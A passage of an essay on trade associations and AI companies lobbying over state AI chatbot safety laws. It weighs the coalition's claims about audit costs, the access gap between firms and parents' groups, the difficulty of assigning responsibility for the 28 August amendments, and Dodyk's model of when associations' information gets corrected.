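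Associations can also speak for small firms that could never send anyone to a hearing, but that claim deserves checking. To show that audits are expensive, the coalition cited companies' experience under the EU's Digital Services Act, whose audit duty applies only to very large platforms and search engines. This is evidence of what audits cost companies such as Google rather than startups.

Critics worry that companies get more access than the people a law is meant to protect. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that in negotiations over state chatbot laws, companies have tried to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Parents' groups can also write letters, and some of their requests succeeded in California, but few can keep a lobbyist in every state capital. Junk worries most about issues that attract little attention, where broad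 support seems to count for less, and many AI bills are issues of this kind.

Responsibility is harder to restore than access. If a court dismisses a family's lawsuit because of the 28 August amendments, the family cannot tell from the letters whether an association, OpenAI or another company wanted the changes. Voters can hold the legislators responsible, but customers and shareholders need to know which company asked for the amendments before they can hold it responsible.

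Dodyk's model suggests that legislators should worry more about whether anyone has a reason to correct the information associations provide than about how much they provide. California's legislators heard from five competing developers as well as their associations. A developer that has already built parental controls, for example, has little reason to defend a rival's claim that they are impossible.
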